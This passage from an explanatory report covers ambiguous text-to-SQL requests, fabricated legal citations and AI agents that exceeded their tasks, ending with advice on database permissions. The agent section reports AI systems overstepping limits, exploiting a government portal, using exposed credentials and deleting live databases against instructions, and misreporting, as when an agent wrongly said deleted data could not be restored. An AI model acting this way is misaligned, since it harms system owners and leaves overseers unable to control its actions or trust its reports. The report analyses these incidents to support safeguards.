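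Benchmark scores have risen quickly. *Spider 2.0* (2024) reported that OpenAI's o1-preview solved 21.3 per cent of 632 tasks from company databases, some with more than 3,000 columns. On a version with 547 tasks, an agent using o1-preview scores 23.58 and the best specialised system scores 90.31, according to the leaderboard in XLANG Lab's *Spider 2.0*. On BIRD, another benchmark, Google claims 80.04 per cent for its Gemini-SQL2 system, compared with about 72.8 for GPT-5.5 and 70.9 for Claude Opus 4.6, according to The Decoder's *Google Research's Gemini-SQL2 tops text-to-SQL benchmarks by a wide margin*.

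These scores are hard to interpret because many of the official answers are doubtful. *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (Jin and Zhu, 2026) reports that experts who checked the questions and answers found errors in 62.8 per cent of tasks in the 547-task version of Spider 2.0 and 52.8 per cent in a smaller version of BIRD. If 63 of every 100 tasks contain an error, a system that scores 90 per cent must match the official answer on at least 53 of the flawed ones. Some of the errors may not affect the answer, and XLANG Lab has kept correcting its tests, partly because it found that many tasks had several valid queries with different correct results. But a high score may partly reflect skill at guessing what the question's author meant.

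The same problem can make models seem less accurate than they are. Xu and colleagues examined 79 BIRD questions that had two valid readings with different answers. The four models averaged 25 per cent accuracy against BIRD's official answers and 57 per cent when the answer to either reading counted as correct.

### Whether models report a choice or ask about it

The bounded request above includes an instruction to list the meanings if several remain, but Xu and colleagues' experiments suggest that the manager shouldn't rely on the model to follow it. They wrote 204 sets of three requests that differed only in one choice, such as whether to count rows or distinct people. One request in each set left the choice open, and the other two each specified a reading. They prompted the model to state any important assumption and to supply queries for other readings.

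The models answered the specific requests correctly in 80 to 98 per cent of cases. But even in sets where a model had computed both readings correctly when asked for each, it often failed to return both for the open request. The success rate in those sets was 58 per cent for Claude Sonnet 5.5, 48 per cent for GPT-6 Sol, 31 per cent for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 15 per cent for GPT-6 Luna. The models did worst on ties, where no model returned both readings in more than one of the 22 sets.

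The models could therefore do the calculation, but their answers often didn't show that there was a choice. Xu and colleagues got better results with a system that first prompts the model only to list the possible readings, then answers each in a separate call. The share of open requests for which it returned every reading was 63 percentage points higher than with a single answer, with no loss of precision on clear requests. The manager can do something similar by first asking, "What could this question mean in this table?"

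Once she has picked a reading, she should add it to her original request as an extra sentence instead of having the model rewrite the request. In Xu and colleagues' tests, adding a clause produced the right result for 80.7 per cent of readings, while two ways of rewriting the request scored 8.5 and 10.5 percentage points lower. The rewritten request usually kept the chosen reading but lost something else, such as a formula or a column.

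A model could also ask the user what she means. *BIRD-INTERACT* (Huo, Xu and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark in which a simulated user makes vague requests, for instance about "elderly people" without giving an age, and the model can ask a limited number of questions before it writes a query. Each task has a second part that depends on the first. GPT-5 completed 8.67 per cent of the tasks when it had to follow a set conversation and 17.00 per cent when it could plan its own work. It improved considerably when given the answers other models had obtained by asking better questions, so its main weakness was in asking questions.

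Those models are now old. Li, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Correctness*, tested Claude Opus 4.8 on 171 tasks from the same benchmark. They kept only tasks that the model could solve once it had every clarification, so their results aren't comparable with the earlier ones. Opus 4.8 solved 22.8 per cent of these tasks without asking anything and 74.3 per cent when it could ask. But more than half of its correct answers when it could ask, or 40.4 per cent of all tasks, rested partly on a guess, because it hadn't asked about every ambiguity marked in the benchmark.

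Opus 4.8 solved 64.9 per cent of the tasks when told to ask two questions and 88.9 per cent when told to ask ten, but the later questions were often a waste of time. With a target of ten, it asked an average of 4.8 questions about real ambiguities, 2.9 about unimportant matters and 1.8 that the user couldn't answer. A real user, unlike the simulated one, might get annoyed and stop replying.

Prompting Opus 4.8 to plan its questions in advance did not fully solve the problem. It planned 4.1 questions on average but asked only 3.3, because after a few answers it became confident and started on the query. Li and colleagues then used software to keep the planned questions in a separate list and block the model from submitting a query until it had asked or deliberately dropped each one. The share of tasks in which the model gave a wrong answer without having asked about an ambiguity fell to 8.2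 per cent, from 17.0 per cent when it asked freely.

Researchers disagree about which ambiguities a system should ask the user to clarify. In *Probing Ambiguity*, Yin, Peng and colleagues (2026) run the competing queries first and ask only if the results differ. In the request "Show $150 wellness programs and day spas", for example, the price might not apply to the spas. Their system tells the user that one reading returns two results and the other six, so the user can choose between them without knowing SQL.

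Liang, Mei and Fan (2026), in *AskWise*, object that two readings of a question can give the same answer on today's data and different answers after a single correction. They took pairs of queries for ambiguous questions and swapped two values in one column of the database. In 424 of 1,206 cases, the queries gave the same answer before the swap but different answers afterwards.

In the gym's table, for example, the paid customers who gave notice from January to March are the same four people as those whose memberships ended from February to April. If a receptionist discovers that customer 5 left on 10 February, the count by end date rises to five, while the count by notice date stays at four. Yin and colleagues' approach is fine for a number the manager needs once. For a monthly report, the model should ask about the difference even when the results match, because the same query will run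 on new data.

### Questions that the data can't answer

Some questions can't be answered from the data, however they are worded. If the manager asks how many customers left because of the price, the model should reply that the table doesn't record reasons for leaving. *LatentRefusal* (2026) separates such unanswerable questions from ambiguous ones, and proposes checking the model's internal signals to decide whether the model should write a query.

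Models have often been bad at declining to answer unanswerable questions. *AbstentionBench* (2025) tested them on more than 35,000 such questions from many fields and found that models designed to reason at length were worse at this. Two of them abstained 24 per cent less on average than similar models without that training, and often invented the missing context. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) concluded that reasoning models can internally recognise that a problem has no solution and still fail to say so. Both studies used models more than a year old, so the exact figures are a poor guide to current ones. However, *GROUND* (2026) describes models as unreliable at recognising an undefined metric and choosing to ask about it.

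In *Never the Number*, Wu (2026) would take the choice away from the model. In his design, a language model interprets the question and phrases the reply, but a conventional program does the calculation and accepts only certain fully specified types of question. If the gym's program has no way to express "left because of the price", the program can't return a number for that. The model could still interpret "lose" wrongly, so the reply should show the exact question that the program answered. The program also can't answer a reasonable new type of question until a programmer adds it.

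### Definitions that a company agrees once

A less restrictive option is for the company to define its terms in advance, in what engineers call a *semantic layer*. According to *Reimagining Text-to-SQL* (2026), this layer maps the words that staff use to the tables and columns, fixes the definition of each measure and limits how the model may combine tables. The gym could record that "lost" means that a paid membership ended and that quarters follow the financial year, so that the manager's original question would have one answer.

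Most of the evidence comes from companies that sell this kind of software. *Semantic Layer vs. Text-to-SQL* (Ganz and Perigaud, 2026) is a comparison published for dbt Labs, one such company. *Semantic Layers for Reliable LLM-Powered Data Analytics* (2026) reports that, with well-prepared data, Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 90.0 per cent of questions correctly by writing SQL and 98.2 per cent by using the semantic layer. GPT-5.3-Codex improved from 84.1 to 100 per cent. The test had only 11 questions.

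The test with less preparation is more informative. dbt Labs' *LLM Semantic Layer Benchmark* notes that the semantic layer could not express three of the 11 questions. *Bounded Semantic Planning and Deterministic Compilation for Reliable Enterprise Text-to-SQL* (2026) reports that it scored 72.7 per cent, compared with 64.5 per cent for writing SQL directly. Eight out of 11 is 72.7 per cent, so the semantic layer apparently gave correct answers to all the questions it could express. When it failed, it typically refused to answer, whereas a model writing its own SQL typically confidently gave a wrong number. A refusal is annoying, but the person asking knows that she doesn't have an answer.

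Another vendor ran a larger test, with 100 questions about a retailer. Three models received either the database structure alone or the structure with a document of business definitions about two pages long (four kilobytes). The document raised accuracy by 17 to 23 percentage points, according to Cube Dev's *semantic-layer-benchmark*. A company would probably gain less if its definitions fit its staff's questions less closely.

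Definitions settle only the choices their writers foresaw. Xu and colleagues point out that a semantic layer usually fixes a measure's formula but not details such as how to handle ties. It also won't stop staff from seeing records they aren't allowed to see. When *GROUND* gave models approved definitions, they calculated every measure correctly, but on 35 to 47 per cent of questions they still broke the rules on who may see which rows. The database itself therefore has to enforce those rules.

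Someone must also choose the definitions, and the gym's finance and marketing teams may want different ones. Agreeing on one in a meeting is better than letting a model choose each time, because people can argue about it before they see which team's results it makes look better.

### Looking for what nobody thought to ask

A serious objection to bounded requests is that they waste what language models do best. The manager can ask precise questions only about things she has already thought of. A model given the whole table and an open question, such as "What is unusual about the people who left?", might find something she would have missed.

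In the gym's table, an AI system might find that four of the seven paying customers who left (1, 2, 4 and 7) hadn't visited for more than a month when they gave notice. A count of lost customers wouldn't show this pattern. The pattern suggests that people stop coming well before they cancel, and that a friendly call in the meantime might bring some of them back.

Such exploration should be allowed, but people should treat its output as a reason to look further, not yet as a fact to report or act on. Australian government staff treated mismatched income records this way before Robodebt.

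The manager can test a lead with narrow questions about the data. She could take everyone who had a paid membership on 1 January 2025 and hadn't given notice, split them by whether they had visited in the previous month, and ask how many in each group gave notice in the next three months. Suppose 30 of 100 absent customers did (30 per cent), compared with 20 of 400 recent visitors (5 per cent). The pattern is then probably real. If the rates were 6 and 5 per cent, she could drop the lead. The comparison needs to include customers who stayed, because some absent customers keep paying. Customer 10, for example, hasn't visited for almost nine months and is still paying.

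She should use a different period from the one in which the model found the pattern. If a model looks for 100 patterns in data where none exists, and each has a 5 per cent chance of appearing by luck, it will find five on average. It may present the most striking one without mentioning the other 99.

Even a confirmed pattern doesn't show that calling people would keep them. Some may have forgotten that they were paying, and a call would remind them to cancel. To find out, the gym could call a random half of its absent customers and compare how many in each half leave.

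## Legal research tools that cite what does not exist

A lawyer who asks a language model for court decisions may get one that no court ever issued, even if the request is clear. A badly worded database query can return the wrong count, but the records behind the count exist. "Who wrote the majority opinion in *Candela Laser Corp. v. Cynosure, Inc.*?" is a data request with one right answer, which anyone can check by opening the opinion.

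### How a false citation arises

A language model without a legal database predicts its answer from patterns in its training text instead of looking cases up. American citations follow a rigid pattern of party names, volume, series of law reports, page and year, so a model can easily fill it with details that belong to no real case. Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist who collects such errors, gives this explanation in The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026). The model is more likely to be right about a famous case than an obscure one, because its training text mentions famous cases more often.

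Legal research companies therefore add retrieval, so the model answers from passages in a database of cases and statutes and links to those passages. This should make invented cases rarer, but *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024) found errors in both the search and the answer.

The search can fetch the wrong passages. The researchers asked Lexis+ AI, a tool from the legal publisher LexisNexis, to define the "moral wrong doctrine" in criminal law. The tool relied on a source about "moral turpitude", which sounds similar but is unrelated. Search software usually looks for similar wording, but a case's relevance also depends on which court decided it, when, and whether a later court overruled it.

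The model can also misread the right passage. AI-Assisted Research, a tool on Thomson Reuters' rival platform Westlaw, reported that a court had recognised players' rights to what they created in the online game Second Life, but the passage it cited described an announcement by the defendant, the company that ran the game.

Both steps went wrong when the researchers asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional. The tool named *Luther v. Locke*, a real case that another judge decided. The search probably matched the plaintiff's surname and the word "judge".

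False citations fall into three types, which need different checks.

| Type | Example | What exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Invented: the source doesn't exist | In 2024, a user reported that Lexis+ AI had cited cases decided in 2025 | Looking for the case |
| Wrong: the source exists but doesn't apply | Lexis+ AI answered a question about bankruptcy deadlines with a case about tax court deadlines | Checking the court, date and subject |
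| Unsupported: the source doesn't say what the answer claims | Westlaw's tool cited *Robers v. United States* for the opposite of what the Supreme Court decided | Reading the passage |

### The Stanford test of legal research tools

Magesh and colleagues, most of them at Stanford, tested how often this happens. They registered their 202 questions before running the test, so that they couldn't pick the ones that the tools got wrong. The questions were of four kinds:

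- 80 on general legal research, including some from bar exam preparation;
- 70 on law that differs between courts or has changed over time;
- 30 on simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion;
- 22 with a false premise, such as a request for a case showing that a pedestrian can steal sunlight from solar panels.

The researchers tested Lexis+ AI, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI, a Thomson Reuters tool that searches only practical guides by the company's own lawyers. For comparison, they tested GPT-4, an OpenAI model, without any database. They ran the questions between March and May 2024 and graded the answers by hand. Another grader, who hadn't seen the first grades, agreed with 85.4 per cent of them in a sample of 48.

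An answer counted as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or cited a source that didn't support it. This definition covers misreading a real case as well as inventing one. For example, an answer that the US Constitution protects same-sex marriage is accurate if it cites *Obergefell v. Hodges*, which established that right. It is a hallucination if it cites *Miranda v. Arizona*, which is about police questioning, and incomplete if it cites nothing. Refusals also counted as incomplete.

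| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, as a share of complete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | About 20% | 62% | About 17% | About 46% |

GPT-4 hallucinated in 43 per cent of its answers, according to LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026). Retrieval therefore helped, but much less than the companies' marketing suggested. Ask Practical Law AI looks as reliable as Lexis+ AI in the fourth column only because it often failed to give a complete answer.

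Westlaw's answers averaged 350 words and Lexis+ AI's 219, and a longer answer has more chances to include a mistake. If errors were spread evenly through the text, Lexis+ AI would have hallucinated about 26 per cent of the time with answers as long as Westlaw's. Length could therefore explain about half of the gap between the two tools' hallucination rates.

The two tools also tended to fail for different reasons. Poor retrieval contributed to 47 per cent of Lexis+ AI's hallucinations and 20 per cent of Westlaw's, while reasoning errors contributed to 28 per cent of Lexis+ AI's and 61 per cent of Westlaw's. Westlaw's tool often found relevant documents and then misread them, so its answer could be wrong even when the link worked.

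### The companies' objections

The first version of the study left out Westlaw's tool because Thomson Reuters had refused the researchers access (LawSites, *In Redo of Its Study, Stanford Finds Westlaw’s AI Hallucinates at Double*, 2024). The company then objected that they had used Ask Practical Law AI for a purpose it wasn't designed for, and that Westlaw's tool was the right one (Artificial Lawyer, *Stanford GenAI Study Debacle*, 2024). After the company granted access, the researchers found that Westlaw's tool gave about twice as many accurate answers as Ask Practical Law AI but also hallucinated almost twice as often.

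Mike Dahn, who ran Westlaw's product management, replied for Thomson Reuters that the test included types of questions customers rarely or never ask. He said the tool was about 90 per cent accurate in the company's own tests, which used hundreds of real research questions. He also argued that users can usually spot mistakes quickly by following the references.

The point about unusual questions is fair, since Magesh and colleagues deliberately chose hard ones and don't claim that their rates apply to everyday use. But outsiders can't assess the 90 per cent figure without the company's questions and grading rules.

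In *Stanford Study Finds Lexis+ AI Provides Accurate Responses at More Than Three*, LexisNexis said that it had already released an improved version, and that it promised "not perfection" but linked citations free of hallucinations. This promise is narrow, because a link to *Luther v. Locke*, a real case, would satisfy it even though the judge in the question doesn't exist.

### What is known about newer tools

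These rates are no longer current. The peer-reviewed version of *Hallucination‐Free* (2025) reports the same tests from 2024, and LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) advises caution because the products it covers appear to be out of date. LLRX's other review finds that error rates have fallen fairly consistently with each generation of models, so current tools probably do better.

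It is harder to say how much better. In 2024, LexisNexis's terms of use prohibited automated access, so the researchers had to paste in each question by hand. Lawyers also had to grade every answer. Few outsiders can repeat that work for each new release.

Recent court cases show the problem hasn't gone away. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* cites a 2026 federal appeals ruling, *United States v. Farris*, as an example of errors from retrieval-based tools. The Straits Times reports that Charlotin's data suggest specialised legal tools are more reliable than general chatbots but still make such errors. But an error rate can't be calculated from court cases, because nobody counts the filings in which the tools' citations were correct.

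### From Mata v. Avianca to two thousand cases

*Mata v. Avianca*, a passenger's injury claim against an airline, made the problem famous in 2023. A New York lawyer cited cases that ChatGPT had invented. He had asked ChatGPT whether they were real, and it had said they were. The judge fined him, a colleague and their firm $5,000. Charlotin's database includes a similar ruling from eight days earlier, according to eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucination Cases* (2025).

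Charlotin's database *AI Hallucination Cases* listed 2,184 cases on 10 October 2026, 1,492 of them American, according to the software company Vaquill. It includes a decision if the court found or implied that someone had relied on material hallucinated by AI. Charlotin also uses his judgement to include some decisions in which AI use was alleged but unconfirmed. The database leaves out fake citations that no court noticed, so it can't show how common fake citations are.

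Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026) reports 574 American cases in the first half of 2026, more than the 526 in all of 2025. But the worldwide number fell in both the second and third quarters of 2026, according to Keckley's *Scholar Warns AI Pitfalls Can Go Beyond Hallucinations* (2026). Lawyers may be checking more carefully or models may be producing fewer false citations, but courts may also be writing about the problem less often because it no longer surprises them.

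Legal Reader also describes the company LawDistrict's analysis of 3,609 errors. Invented cases made up 53 per cent of them, misdescribed real cases 26 per cent and false quotations 20 per cent. The true share of misdescribed cases is probably higher, because a judge notices at once when a case can't be found, but has to read a real one to discover that someone misdescribed it. In 60 per cent of the American cases, the person responsible had no lawyer.

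A Louisiana case from May 2026 shows how a partial check can fail. Judge Jerry Edwards Jr was considering a motion to exclude evidence from an injury case, The Straits Times reports, when he found seven quotations in the lawyer's brief that either didn't appear in the decisions cited or misrepresented them. The lawyer had written the brief with Anthropic's Claude. After a law clerk caught other invented quotations in the first draft, the lawyer asked Claude to correct the errors and filed the result without reading it. The judge fined him $1,000 and sent him on a three-hour course, but granted part of his motion.

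Courts usually punish lawyers for failing to check citations, not for using AI. In *Malkeet Lnu v. Blanche*, lawyers filed briefs citing several nonexistent cases and then denied using AI. The federal appeals court for the western states said it sanctioned them for breaching duties that apply however a lawyer prepares a document, according to WilmerHale's *California Adopts Law To Impose New Guardrails On Attorneys And Arbitrators* (2026).

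Judges have made the same mistake. Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026) describes a federal judge in Mississippi who temporarily blocked a state law on teaching about diversity. His order cited a nonexistent appeal decision, included invented extracts from the law and mentioned statements by people who didn't exist. The judge said that a law clerk had used AI and that the errors were clerical. In October 2026 an appeals court cancelled a later order and reassigned the case to another judge. Unlike the Louisiana brief, which a judge could check before it had any effect, the Mississippi order took effect with the errors in it.

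### California's law on lawyers

Governor Newsom signed SB 574, on lawyers' use of generative AI, on the same day as California's laws on clinical software and firing. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to Benesch's *California's New AI Law* (2026), the legislators who considered it had heard about a California lawyer whose brief was drafted with ChatGPT, and 21 of its 23 quotations were invented.

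The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 574*, says that a lawyer "shall not delegate the practice of law" to generative AI. A lawyer who uses it for help must:

- take reasonable steps to verify its output and correct any errors;
- tell the court about its use in documents submitted there;
- keep confidential information out of systems that unauthorised people can access.

Under a separate rule, no court filing may contain a citation, whether from AI or not, that a lawyer responsible for the filing hasn't "personally verified". Mondaq's *California Enacts Rules Governing Lawyers’ Use Of Generative AI* (2026) interprets this to mean that the lawyer can't rely solely on someone else's check. Law firms normally share responsibility for their lawyers' violations of the rule.

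The law doesn't define "delegate", which Artificial Lawyer's *California SB 574* (2026) criticised before the bill passed. If a lawyer asks an AI system for ten cases on a point, reads them and builds her argument on two, that is presumably assistance. If the system chooses the argument, writes the brief and picks the cases, and she confirms only that each case is real and accurately described, she has verified every citation but may still have delegated the practice of law. Choosing which argument to make for a client is a decision, and checking the citations can't show that it was a good one.

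"Verified" is unclear too. According to Farella Braun + Martel's *SB 574 Advances*, an earlier version required lawyers to have "personally read and verified" each citation, but the final law drops "read". A lawyer could click the link, see that the case exists, and claim to have verified the citation. That check would expose an invented case, but not the misuse of *Robers*.

Lawyers can also avoid sanctions under the citation rule by withdrawing or correcting the document within 21 days of a challenge. This is fair to someone who made an honest mistake, but it lets a careless lawyer leave the checking to the other side. The duty to disclose AI use may not help judges much either. If most lawyers use AI for something, judges will see a disclosure on every brief and still not know which citations to look up.

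SB 574 also creates a reserved decision, by forbidding arbitrators to delegate any part of their decision-making to generative AI.

### A link, a quotation and a person who opens the source

For retrieval to be safe, the tool should link each claim to its source and quote the passage it relies on, and a person should open the source and read that passage in context.

Opening the link exposes most invented cases, because it leads nowhere or to a different case. Software can do this check, for example by blocking the filing of any brief with a citation that isn't in a legal database. Lee, in *AI Hallucinations and the Discipline of Legal Authority*, would welcome such tools for obvious fabrications, but points out that the lawyer must also describe the authority accurately.

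With the quotation, a reader can find the right paragraph in a fifty-page opinion within seconds. If the words aren't there, the quotation is false. A genuine quotation can still mislead. The words about players' rights in Second Life appear in the court's opinion, but only the surrounding text shows that the court was describing the company's announcement.

The reader also has to check that the case, and any older decision described in the cited passage, is still good law. When the researchers asked Lexis+ AI when the "undue burden" standard applies to abortion laws, the tool cited a real case that no court had overturned and marked it as sound. But the passage the tool relied on described an older Supreme Court decision, which the Court had overruled in 2022.

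Claims without a citation need the most careful checking. Westlaw's tool sometimes stated a rule from an overruled case without naming the case. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the software removed citations to cases Westlaw had flagged as bad law but kept the sentences based on them. The reader then has no link to check for the statements most likely to be false.

Asking the model to check its own citations is no substitute, as the lawyers in New York and Louisiana discovered.

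### When checking costs more than searching

Checking 20 citations at three minutes each takes an hour. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how long the research would otherwise take and how many citations are bad.

Suppose a lawyer needs two hours to find and read the relevant parts of 20 cases by hand. With an AI tool, she spends five minutes getting an answer and an hour checking it, so she saves 55 minutes if every citation is good. Each bad citation takes her another 12 minutes to replace.

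| Bad citations out of 20 | Three minutes per check | Six minutes per check |
|---|---|---|
| None | Saves 55 minutes | Loses 5 minutes |
| Two | Saves 31 minutes | Loses 29 minutes |
| Five | Loses 5 minutes | Loses 65 minutes |

Three minutes is realistic if the tool quotes the passage and the point is simple. If she has to search a long opinion for support, six minutes may not be enough, and she would do better to research by hand from the start.

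Magesh and colleagues argue that lawyers must either check every statement, which reduces the time saved, or neglect their professional duties. The table supports this only in part. A lawyer has to read the cases she cites however she finds them, so the tool can save her only the time spent searching. She saves a lot of time in an unfamiliar area of law, where she might spend an hour looking for the right search terms, but little in her own speciality, where she already knows the leading cases.

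The tool may save no time when a user is looking up a simple fact. To check who wrote the opinion in *Candela Laser*, she has to open the opinion, which she could have done without asking the tool.

If two of the 20 citations are bad and she checks only five at random to save time, she has a 55 per cent chance of missing both, and even one invented case can lead to a fine. Sampling makes more sense for internal notes that nobody will act on or file.

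Even a full check covers only the cases in the answer. If the tool missed a recent decision against her client, all 20 citations could be real, current and accurately described, and her argument could still fail. To find that decision, she has to search for cases that support the other side, which takes time that the table leaves out.

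## Agents that went beyond what they were asked to do

An agent can do harm before it answers, because it opens websites, runs commands and reads files along the way, whereas a wrong count or a false citation does no harm until someone relies on it. Someone who asks an agent only for data may therefore discover later that the agent broke into a server to get it.

### A question about skin medicines

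In June 2026 OpenAI was training and evaluating an experimental model that it did not intend to release and that lacked some of the safeguards in its public products. According to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), one of the model's tasks was to research government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in Victoria, Australia. OpenAI uses such questions to train models to find and analyse public information, and it expected the model to use published statistics.

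With a stated year and a list of medicines, this is a data request. The model should have returned a published figure or replied that the published tables didn't contain one. Instead, it took unauthorised actions when it had trouble getting the data, according to News' *OpenAI apologizes to Australia over unauthorized AI access to government websites* (2026).

The model found a weakness in the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a public website about Australia's national health insurance run by the agency Services Australia. The weakness let the model run commands on the server without an account. The model retrieved internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics. It also wrote files to the server, although answering the question didn't require changing anything.

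OpenAI found no evidence that the model had opened any patient's records. Australian officials said the portal holds only aggregate statistics and is separate from the systems that handle individual claims. That separation limited the damage and did not depend on the model's behaviour.

OpenAI's models also reached systems at three other agencies while looking for statistics, and the line between public and private was less clear there:

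- At the New South Wales crime statistics bureau, a model used credentials that the public mapping tool supplies to every visitor's browser, and received configuration details and logs as well as website data.
- At Victoria's health department, agents found an exposed access key and used it to retrieve settings and aggregate survey results. OpenAI said it was unclear how much of this the department had meant to be accessible.
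- At the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, agents downloaded statistics that appear to have been public. They also tried to bypass access controls and failed.

An agent asked for a figure may use an exposed access key to get that figure, where a person might first ask whether she was allowed to use the key.

### Who knew about the breach, and when

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the sequence of events from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released in November. The dates are Australian.

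| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the Medicare portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an address that Services Australia keeps for tip-offs from the public |
| 11 September | Agency staff see the email |
| 15 September | They confirm the weakness |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learn of the breach |
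| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese makes it public |

OpenAI took 83 days to tell the agency about the breach, and its security team knew about it for at least 29 of those days. OpenAI found the breach only because it had started to review old training runs after its agents broke into the AI model host Hugging Face in July.

The agency's own monitoring did not detect the breach either. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary hearing on 6 October that the breach was "not super-sophisticated" and agreed that it might have gone undiscovered without OpenAI's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

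The email was also wrong about credentials. It said OpenAI had found no evidence that the model accessed any, but the company's public account, *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), published on 28 September, lists credentials among the things the model retrieved. Kwon told the hearing that the company had waited because it wanted to understand the facts, and that it should have warned the agency with partial information. He was right about the warning, but an agency that receives an early one should treat any reassurances in it as provisional and change its passwords anyway.

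### What OpenAI and the government changed

Kwon said in KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* that OpenAI now monitors models in real time during tests, and that an alarm goes off if they use the internet in ways they shouldn't. The company told the New South Wales government about another incident within 48 hours, down from 83 days, but the alarm did not stop the agent from getting in. OpenAI has also added network restrictions, which can keep an agent out.

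By the time of the Australian inquiry's hearing, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents in which its agents took actions that people hadn't intended. It was reviewing agent testing as far back as November 2025, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*. Anthropic told the inquiry that it had searched hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no similar breach of an Australian government site.

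On 10 November the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review. It plans to create a regulator that can penalise AI companies for breaking safety rules, refusing independent checks of their models or failing to report incidents quickly, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The government has not published the full review and expects to introduce the legislation in 2027, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*.

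OpenAI will probably face no penalty. The federal police said they had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. Albanese called the direct consequences minor, which is consistent with OpenAI's account of what the model took.

One recommendation is to consider a new offence for a company whose model does harm that the company failed to take reasonable steps to prevent. Its scope would depend heavily on what counts as reasonable. Telling a model to use public sources is a weak precaution if the company could have blocked the model's access to all other sources.

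Companies that report breaches promptly are expected to get some protection from penalties. This is sensible, because companies that faced the full penalty for every breach they found would have a reason not to look for them.

### Two deleted databases

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with a coding agent from Replit. He had declared a freeze and repeatedly told the agent to change nothing without his permission, but it deleted the live database, which held records on about 1,200 executives and nearly as many companies.

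The agent then told him that he couldn't restore the data, but he tried the restore function and it worked. An agent's report of damage it caused needs the same checking as any other answer. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised. The company began keeping the development database separate from the live one and added a mode in which the agent can discuss changes but not make them.

A similar deletion followed in April 2026 at PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental firms. According to its founder, Jer Crane, a Cursor coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6 was doing a routine job on a test system when a credential didn't work. The agent found another credential in an unrelated file and used it to delete the storage that held the live database and its backups in nine seconds. That credential was meant for managing web addresses, but the hosting company's system also accepted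 it for deletions. The host later recovered the data.

Lemkin gave a clear instruction, so better wording would have helped him little. At PocketOS, the job didn't involve the live database. In both cases, the agent could delete the data because the surrounding system didn't block it.

### Instructions and permissions

An *instruction* is text that a model takes into account when it produces its next step. A *permission* is a rule that other software enforces on that step. If a manager writes "do not delete anything", the model will usually comply, but the database will reject every delete command if the agent's account has no right to delete.

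A model may fail to follow an instruction because it misreads the instruction or gives more weight to finishing the task. In a long session, the software may also drop the instruction when it shortens the earlier conversation to make room.

Even a small failure rate adds up over many steps. Suppose an agent takes 200 steps a day in which an instruction matters, and follows it in 99.9 per cent of them. If the failures are independent, the agent has about an 18 per cent chance of failing at least once on a given day. A better model would fail less often, but a more capable one can also do more when it fails.

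Permissions also fail, usually because someone set them up badly. The Medicare portal was supposed to let visitors look up statistics, but it let one of them write files. PocketOS's credential allowed far more than its purpose required. It is therefore safer to limit both what the agent can reach and what each system will accept from it.

Permissions also can't replace a well-written request. An agent with read-only access could still have returned any of the five possible counts of the gym's lost customers.

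### Permissions for a data task

Suppose the gym wants an agent to answer questions about membership every month. It needs six kinds of restriction.

| Restriction | At the gym | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only account | The agent can look up records but not change or delete them | It reads something private |
| Named tables and fields | It sees membership types and dates, but not names, bank details or health notes | Someone recognises a person in a small group |
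| Limits on rows and time | 500 rows per query, 5,000 a day, and access for one hour | It discloses a few sensitive rows |
| No route out | It can't browse the web, send email or upload files | The person asking sees data she shouldn't |
| Log | The database records every query where the agent can't alter the record | Nobody reads the log |
| Separate approval for changes | The agent drafts a correction and a manager applies it from her own account | She approves it without reading it |

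An engineer can set up the first two restrictions in a few lines. Below, the first command creates a *view*, which shows only selected parts of a table, and the second lets the agent's account, which has no other rights, read that view.

```sql
CREATE VIEW membership_dates AS
SELECT customer_number, membership, notice_given, membership_ended
FROM customers;

GRANT SELECT ON membership_dates TO reporting_agent;
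```

If the agent tries to delete a customer or read bank details, the database returns an error. The agent may then look for another way to do it, as the one at PocketOS did, so the gym must also make sure the agent can't find an administrator's password in a shared folder.

The daily limit on rows exists because an agent can query the same table repeatedly. With only a limit of 500 rows per query, it could copy a table of 10,000 customers in 20 queries.

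Limits on which websites an agent can reach have to cover indirect routes. At the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, OpenAI's agents used other companies' browsing and download services to fetch statistics. A list of forbidden websites does little if the agent can ask a permitted website to fetch the page. A short list of permitted websites is safer, and an agent that only answers questions about membership doesn't need access to any.

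The log would not have prevented the Medicare breach, but if someone had read it the same day, the agency could have fixed the weakness in June. The gym could set the database to alert a person whenever it refuses a command, since a reporting agent should almost never trigger a refusal.

When a change needs a manager's approval, only the manager's account should be able to make it, so that nothing changes until she acts. If the agent's account can also make the change, the rule that it must ask first is still only an instruction, which the agent might not follow.

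### How reading can do harm

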